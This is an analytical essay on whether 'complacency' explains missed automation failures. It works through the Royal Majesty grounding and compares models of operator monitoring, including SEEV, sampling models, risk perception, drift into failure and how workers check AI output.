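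All the watch officers testified that they hadn't seen the codes. If they were telling the truth, they looked at the screen without noticing them. If each look had given an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing the codes, the chance of missing them all 32 times would have been about 3 percent. So either the codes were much harder to notice than that, or the looks weren't independent. Perhaps the officers had learned to copy the coordinates and ignore the rest of the screen, which would be a habit of covert sampling that no eye tracker could have detected.

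The NTSB report suggests how such a habit could develop. The GPS signal had failed before, usually for a few minutes, in episodes that the officers called "chopping". The codes appeared each time, but the map also jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. An officer could learn from this that the position was good as long as the alarm was quiet. The Board called a crew's reliance on a backup warning in place of the main indication "primary/backup inversion", a term from Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. This explanation is still a sketch, but a simulator study could test it. If it is right, officers who have experienced a silent GPS failure should read the codes more often afterwards than officers whose failures have all set off the alarm. If larger characters help both groups equally and past failures make no difference, the habit wasn't the problem.

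The strongest case for calling anyone on the ship complacent concerns Loran-C, an older navigation system that used radio stations on land. It worked independently of the GPS, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified that he didn't use it to verify the GPS. The company required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but didn't require them to compare the two systems. An officer plotting a position was already in the chart room, where he could read both, so comparing them would have taken very little effort. An error of a few miles is harmless in the open ocean but dangerous near Nantucket's shoals, and one comparison that evening would have revealed an error of some 15 miles. It is hard to think of a plausible weighing of effort against risk that would make it best never to compare them on the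 approach to land. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, then, the second officer was checking Loran-C too seldom. Defenders of the term can fairly claim this finding, though it is much narrower than "the crew were complacent".

The chief officer, who had the watch before him, said he did compare the systems at 5 and 6 p.m., and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. If the drift had been steady, Loran-C should have put the ship about 14 miles to the west. The Board found no evidence that Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The chief officer may have misread the display, misremembered the readings or never taken them. The company didn't require a written record of such readings, so there is no way to tell which from the evidence.

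He did look for the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 6:45 p.m. a target appeared on his radar roughly where and when he expected it. It was probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. He couldn't identify it by eye in the glare of the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. He had detected a target and misidentified it. A more careful officer might have told the master that the sighting was unconfirmed, but the coincidence could have misled that officer too.

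The second officer's mistakes are harder to classify. From about 8:30 p.m. the lookouts told him of a yellow light and then of several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and Nantucket would have appeared if it had been set to twelve. He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't, and later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

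The watch officer can't have failed to detect what the lookouts told him. His explanation suggests that he didn't understand what the missing buoy meant, but he may also have had doubts and been reluctant to admit them, since he had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. The false report to the master was wrong either way. The Board had little chance of finding out more, because the cruise line had released him after the accident and he was no longer in the country. The Board took part in the Coast Guard's inquiry but couldn't summon witnesses itself.

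The report is also unclear about whether the officers would have understood the GPS codes if they had noticed them. It states that their testimony indicated they knew what the codes meant, but it also cites their lack of knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode as evidence of poor training. Larger characters would help officers who knew the codes and overlooked them, but officers who didn't know them would need training.

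An investigator can identify some useful changes without resolving any of this. The officers normally set the ship's shallow-water alarm to three metres beneath the keel, but on this voyage someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. According to the Board, the alarm at its usual setting might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) used the Board's report to prepare a Why-Because Analysis, which traces an accident backwards by asking whether each event would have happened without an earlier one. This test can pick out a factor like the alarm setting, whatever the second officer was thinking.

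The Board did all this without calling the officers complacent. The word "complacency" appears in its report only in a footnote, in the title of the 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Its statement of probable cause begins with the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge system. "Overreliance" is also a judgement, since it implies that they should have relied on the system less, but the report specifies which displays they relied on and which they neglected. In the same statement, the Board also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

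*The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, a retelling on the boating website BoatTest, attributes the accident partly to fatigue and "navigational complacency". The Board had ruled out fatigue, noting that the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before the last one. "Complacency" is harder to rule out because it could refer to the unread codes, the neglected Loran-C, the misidentified buoy or the lights that nobody investigated. These problems call for different remedies. The Board recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, and systems that compare position receivers automatically. The guide posted on the bridge already told officers to notify the master if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time, so an order to call him would not have been a new remedy for the missing buoy.

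## Which existing models come closest to such an explanation?

Christopher Wickens's model of where people look comes closest. It predicts where an operator will look from the layout of the displays and the demands of the work, without assuming anything about his character. It also implies that moving a display or making it more conspicuous would change where he looks. It is weaker at explaining how an operator's expectations change after long experience with a reliable machine. Other models explain that change or provide a standard for how often he should have looked, but they are also incomplete.

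### A standard for checking

Moray and Inagaki's definition of complacency can be applied only if the best rate of checking is known. Bagheri and Jamieson worked out such a rate in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model covers a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. A cost function scores how each participant divides attention among the tasks, so researchers can judge how efficient that division is.

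According to the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the computer is. In the example of the ship's pump, by contrast, the best interval between checks doubled when the pump failed a quarter as often. The results differ because a failed pump does damage until the engineer notices, whereas a fault that the computer missed in the 1993 gauge experiment disappeared after ten seconds. Checking the gauges could therefore reveal only faults that had begun in the previous ten seconds.

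By a rough calculation, the computer's reliability affects how often people should look only when catching a fault is worth the effort of between about nine and 30 looks. Suppose people recognise every fault they look at. If the computer misses two faults in a ten-minute block, one look in 30 finds a fault, whether people look every ten seconds or every minute. If it misses seven, about one look in nine does. When catching a fault is worth more than 30 looks, every extra look is worthwhile in both cases, until people are looking every ten seconds and catching everything. When it is worth less than about nine looks, they shouldn't look at all.

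This may explain a puzzling result of that experiment: people whose computer missed seven faults in each block did not catch a larger share of them than people whose computer missed two. If the best rate of looking was the same for both groups, the first group had no reason to look more often. Both groups could still have been looking too rarely. Someone who looks every 30 seconds catches a third of the faults, about the same share as the constant-reliability group caught.

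When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with a constantly and highly reliable computer monitored in a more "expensive" way. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. This is good evidence against the idea that people gradually relax as a machine keeps working reliably. It is weaker evidence against Moray and Inagaki's version, since an operator who goes from looking every minute to every 30 seconds is still looking too seldom if the best interval is ten seconds. "Expensive" monitoring also isn't necessarily too infrequent, because people can waste effort by staring at a fuel gauge that hardly changes.

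A standard like this can acquit an operator. It can't explain why he looked when he did.

### Predicting where people look

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, described a model called SEEV, which predicts how people distribute their looks among the areas of a workplace:

attention to an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

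Salience is how much the area stands out, and effort is the work of moving one's eyes there from somewhere else. Expectancy depends on how often something happens in the area, and value depends on how important the task is that the area serves.

Suppose the ship's engineer has a leak to repair and a temperature display to watch. In this invented example, the leak scores 3 for salience, 0 for effort, 4 for expectancy and 1 for value, or 8 in total. The display scores 1, 2, 1 and 4, and its total is 1 − 2 + 1 + 4 = 4. If looks are proportional to the scores, a third of the engineer's looks go to the display. Moving it next to the leak removes the effort and raises its share to 6 in 14, or 43 percent. If instead the display stays where it is and years of normal readings reduce its expectancy to 0, its share falls to 3 in 11, or 27 percent.

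Nothing in the formula stands for complacency. An operator neglects a display because it is inconspicuous, distant or rarely changes, and "complacent" is at most a name for the result. The formula also offers a rough standard, since a sensible operator should look where something important is likely to happen, even if that place is inconspicuous or hard to reach. But the person using the model has to choose the scores. If he lowers the display's value score after seeing that the engineer ignored it, the new score only restates the claim that the engineer didn't care.

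Wickens and his colleagues used SEEV to build a computational model of complacency for a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts operate. People either steered the arm by hand, following an orange line on the screen, or used an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and six faultless trials. On the seventh trial, the system received the wrong coordinates, so the guidance led the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

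The model assigned each display a value and a rate of change that depended on how much the automation was doing. It used these to predict how long people would take to look at the display that revealed the error, and therefore how often the arm would hit something or enter a forbidden zone. Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.97 across the three conditions.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only three points. Random numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. Wickens also reported that the orange line barely hurt people's performance when it was wrong, so the correlation mostly reflects how much worse they did with the autopilot. And a correlation can be high even when every prediction is too low. People did worse than the model predicted, which Wickens explained by saying "The eyeball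 is attending. The mindball is not." His explanation agrees with Duley's finding that people miss faults on gauges in their line of sight, but it needs evidence of inattention other than the misses themselves.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) had already extended SEEV to cover this step. Their version, N-SEEV, predicts both where a pilot will look and whether he will notice an unexpected event. They compared its predictions with the rates at which pilots missed such events in 25 studies. N-SEEV is closer to what an accident investigator needs, because it could estimate how often an ordinary pilot would miss a particular signal in a particular cockpit.

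A mechanism should also imply a remedy that works. Wickens described an experiment with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several faultless blocks, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants also had a side view of the traffic, which showed the altitudes missing from the ordinary radar picture. The side view required no change in anyone's attitude, and it helped slightly when the aid was right and a great deal the first time it was wrong. People who had it also answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

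These results are less certain to hold for experts in complex workplaces. Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, meaning that the more work a machine takes over, the better people do while it works and the worse they do when it fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this pattern in 2020 with eight crews of professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. More automation did not detectably change how quickly or how well the crews dealt with a fault, and by the researchers' own measure it improved the crews' awareness of the situation.

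Mica Endsley objected that eight crews were too few and that a valve had stuck in every scenario, so the fault was very unlikely to have surprised anyone after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a larger dataset from the same series of experiments also showed no effect on performance. Perhaps professional crews look at displays because procedures require it, and SEEV would have to include this as another reason for looking.

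### How experience changes checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model addresses the part that SEEV leaves to the modeller. In it, features of the person, the machine and the situation produce a "complacency potential", a tendency to attend less closely to a particular system. When other tasks compete for attention, this tendency leads the operator to check the system less or to accept its output without considering other information. Two feedback loops then change the tendency. It grows as long as nothing goes wrong, because each omitted check seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, and it shrinks when the operator experiences a failure.

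The loops are the most useful part of the model. They imply that operators who experience failures in training will check more often afterwards, which an experimenter can test without using the word "complacency". But they specify only the direction of each change. A mechanistic version would have to specify how many uneventful checks it takes to double the interval between looks, and how much of that increase a single failure reverses.

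If "complacency potential" refers to whatever makes people check less, it reintroduces the label. Researchers could then drop it, connect the machine's reliability directly to the operator's attention, and make the same predictions. The term is worth keeping only if it refers to something that researchers can measure beforehand and that differs from better-known traits.

Gawron's review for MITRE describes a study of 40 students. Those with high scores for complacency potential did worse at monitoring the automated system, as one would expect, but they also did worse at tracking a target by hand. People who neglect a machine because they trust it should have more attention left for manual tasks. The complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention and at 0.60 with one about boredom proneness, so perhaps the complacency questionnaire mostly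 identified absent-minded students. The experimenters concluded that personality is related to who succumbs to complacency. That may be true, but a general tendency to lose concentration would explain the results without any reference to automation.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* approaches the same problem with a computer simulation. It concedes to the critics that researchers knew when monitoring declines and how to prevent it, for example by returning control to the operator from time to time, but had no strong psychological theory of why. Connectionist models consist of simple units whose connections become stronger or weaker with experience. Such a network could explain the decline without invoking a homunculus or self-satisfaction. Checking could weaken merely because it never achieves anything, and a period of manual control could strengthen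 it by making it useful again.

### What the operator believes and what he accepts

Gemma Innes-Jones proposes speaking of risk perception and risk tolerance. In her account, quoted by Aerossurance, the operator weighs the lower workload that comes from monitoring less against the risk of a failure. Her terms seem to be more than another substitution, because they correspond to separate quantities in the pump example. Risk perception is the failure rate the engineer believes in, and risk tolerance depends on how much a failure matters to him compared with the trouble of checking.

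Suppose two engineers look after the worse pump, which fails once in 50 hours and should be checked every half hour. One wrongly believes it fails once in 200 hours. The other knows the true rate but counts the damage as 100 an hour instead of 400. By the formula for the best interval, both will check once an hour. An investigator couldn't distinguish them by their logs, but telling both the true failure rate would bring the first back to half-hourly checks and leave the second checking once an hour.

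The proposal breaks complacency into smaller parts, provided that somebody measures them. Perception is easier to measure, because a researcher can ask for an estimate and compare it with the record. Tolerance can easily become a name for whatever remains unexplained. An investigator may decide that a worker who saw a danger and carried on must have been tolerant of it, when he may have had no authority to stop the job. Neither term describes the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who seem to have read a screen every hour without noticing the codes on it.

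Using a different word also doesn't guarantee a different remedy. After Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach, it recommended that Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, review how it develops the leadership, people management and risk perception of staff who lead work there. That may have been good advice, but it focused on improving people, which is the kind of remedy critics say the word "complacency" encourages.

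### Checking the output of AI

The newest models apply similar reasoning to people who check an AI system's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which concerns the time that such systems save, predicts that a worker's checking time falls in line with the logarithm of the system's error rate. It also predicts that, when workers know the error rate and still find checking worthwhile, a better system won't reduce the share of errors that get through.

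A simple example produces the second prediction, even though it sounds wrong. Suppose that a draft may contain one serious error, that every five minutes of checking has an even chance of finding it, and that missing it leads to nearly five hours of extra work. Checking is worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls to 2.5 percent. After that, another minute of checking saves, on average, less than a minute of work.

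| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 minutes | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5 minutes | 2.5% |
| 2.5% | None | 2.5% |

If *q* is the error rate, the best checking time in minutes is 5 log₂(*q*/2.5%). A manager who bought a better system might see checking time fall from fifteen minutes to five while as many bad drafts got through as before. He could easily conclude that his staff had become complacent, although they had checked for the best length of time in both cases.

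Workers who trust the system too much behave differently. If one of them believes that 5 percent of the drafts contain an error when 20 percent do, he will check for five minutes and let 10 percent through. He loses about 12 minutes per draft because of this mistake. A colleague who overestimates the rate by the same factor, at 80 percent, loses only about five. This is why *Counting the Bandages* advises people who have to be wrong about a system to "be wrong in the paranoid direction".

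Overtrust should make work faster but lower its quality. The paper cites an experiment that found this effect when consultants used an AI model for a task that looked ordinary but that the model handled badly. They finished sooner than a control group and were wrong more often. According to the paper, published data aren't yet enough to choose between the possible readings of the evidence, but an experiment that varied the stakes or told participants the error rate could be. Workers can't look up that rate, so a company would have to estimate it by auditing drafts.

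*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) presents a process model of how people check AI output and what they retain. The author tested the model only in simulations, which can show that its assumptions produce a certain pattern of checking, but not that people check that way. Claude, an AI model, drafted the manuscript and the code, and the author reports checking every number from the simulations against the code's output.

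In driving research, *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) takes a comparable approach, treating the division of attention between driving and other tasks as an optimisation problem. Such models are appealing because a single calculation can both predict what drivers will do and provide a standard for judging it. But researchers can make almost any pattern of glances look optimal if they infer a driver's priorities from the glances they are trying to explain. Even if they measure those priorities separately, the standard still depends on what the driver cares about. A long look at a phone might be optimal for a driver who gives little weight to pedestrians, but that wouldn't excuse it.

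### What the machine was doing

All these models need a description of the failure itself. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters had relied too much on one simple type, in which an automatic function suddenly stops. Their classification separates such elementary failures from systemic failures and interaction breakdowns. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but in conditions its designers didn't plan for, or it may hide a broken component by compensating for it. In an interaction breakdown, it may enter a mode that the operator can't see. They listed human and organisational slips and misconceptions separately.

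In one of the 2024 commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez used the classification to sort 93 failures from experiments on automated driving. They counted 82 as interaction breakdowns, mostly unexpected or hidden modes, whereas Skraaning and Jamieson had thought another type was dominant. Only two studies used a systemic failure. Another commentator, Loft, pointed out a related weakness in experiments like his own. Participants usually face failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the machine fails. Real operators also learn when it fails, for example in icing conditions, and can save their checks for those occasions. A model that represents expectancy by a single failure rate will give wrong predictions for them.

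Skraaning and Jamieson call their types "mechanisms", but the term covers only how the automation and the people around it failed. It deliberately leaves out how an operator detects or responds to the failure, so their work supplies only the first part of an explanation. The categories also overlap. Skraaning and Jamieson classified the 1972 Everglades crash as an inadvertent deactivation, one of the human slips, but Endsley objected that people also switch automation off by accident when its interface is poorly designed. Skraaning and Jamieson later reworded parts of the classification so that readers would be less likely to blame operators.

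*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) notes that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as people draw wider boundaries around the system, and recommends that researchers accept several definitions side by side. It adds that such a classification may help testers think of hazards, even if it doesn't directly improve understanding of how to prevent them. Researchers could also accept several definitions of "complacency", as long as each researcher states which one a result depends on.

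### The critics' own terms

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed studying characteristics of performance instead of uncertain states of mind. One of their sources is a 1993 book in which Hollnagel described four modes of control. In the scrambled mode, a person's next action is close to random, as in a panic. In the opportunistic mode, the person responds to whatever stands out. In the tactical mode, the person follows a plan or procedure, and in the strategic mode, the person also considers longer-term goals. The mode depends largely on how much time the person thinks is available.

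An observer can look for some of these differences. An engineer in the tactical mode reads the temperature when his round requires it, while one in the opportunistic mode reads it when something draws his attention, and will probably take longer to notice a silent failure. If his employer relieves him of dealing with the leak and he returns to his regular round, that modestly supports the account. But researchers have to infer how much time a person *thinks* he has, just as they infer trust. Saying that he was in the opportunistic mode also explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the failure he missed. Nor do the modes explain whether a person who checks will recognize that something is wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted their position every hour, as a tactical crew should, and still ran aground.

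"Drift into failure" is a bolder replacement, which Dekker defines in *Why we need new accident models* as the slow, incremental movement of an organisation's operations towards the limits of safety under the pressure of scarcity and competition. His example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000 after the thread wore away inside a nut that held its horizontal tail in position. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the nut and the screw it moved along every 300 to 350 flight hours, but a series of small extensions had raised the interval to about 2,550 hours by 1996.

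Dekker decomposes the case well. He gives the date and size of each extension and describes mechanics who worked at night through access panels too small for them to see what they were greasing. The airline also extended the interval between wear measurements to about 9,550 hours, although the manufacturer had recommended 3,600. By the square-root rule for the pump, an interval 2.65 times as long would be right only if the problem were about seven times rarer than the manufacturer had assumed. The airline could not have known whether this was so, because nobody required the technicians to record their measurements.

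The rule is only a rough guide to a part that wears gradually, but by Moray and Inagaki's standard this looks like a strong case of complacency, in an organisation rather than an operator. Dekker's own explanation resembles Parasuraman and Manzey's first feedback loop. Every uneventful flight seemed to show that the last extension had been safe, which encouraged the next one.

As a general theory, drift has the faults that Dekker finds in folk models. He writes that all open systems are "continually adrift" within their limits of safety. If so, the theory fits both airlines that have accidents and airlines that haven't yet drifted far enough to have one, and no observation could contradict it. He also suggests that large organisations seem to generate "an obscure energy and drift of their own", which relabels the drift without explaining it. He extends the idea from a worn nut to the two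 Space Shuttle disasters, where the decisions were of quite different kinds.

The claim that financial pressure drives drift can be tested. If it is true, airlines in financial difficulty should lengthen their maintenance intervals more than prosperous ones that fly the same aircraft. Dekker also recommends Nancy Leveson's control models, in which each level of an organisation restricts the level below and needs feedback about whether the restrictions work. These models are more specific than "drift" because an investigator can check whether the wear measurements ever reached the people who set the intervals.

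Drift is less open to the criticism that it assigns blame, since it describes "normal people doing normal work." It may go too far in avoiding blame, because somebody approved each extension and it is fair to ask what evidence they had.

### The candidates compared

The table sets the main candidates against what an explanation of a missed failure has to cover.

| | What the operator could see | When he looks | Whether he recognises what he sees | How often he should look | A change it points to |
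|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model | Partly | No | No | Yes | Make each look cheaper |
| SEEV and N-SEEV | Yes | Yes | Only in N-SEEV | Partly | Move the display or make it stand out |
| Parasuraman and Manzey's model | No | Direction of change only | Partly | No | Let operators meet failures in training |
| Innes-Jones's risk perception and tolerance | No | Partly | No | No | Correct the estimate of risk, or change the stakes |
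| *Counting the Bandages* | Partly | How long he checks | Partly | Yes | Make errors easier to find |
| Skraaning and Jamieson's failure types | Partly | No | No | No | Test people with more types of failure |
| Hollnagel's control modes | No | Partly | No | No | Give operators time to follow a plan |
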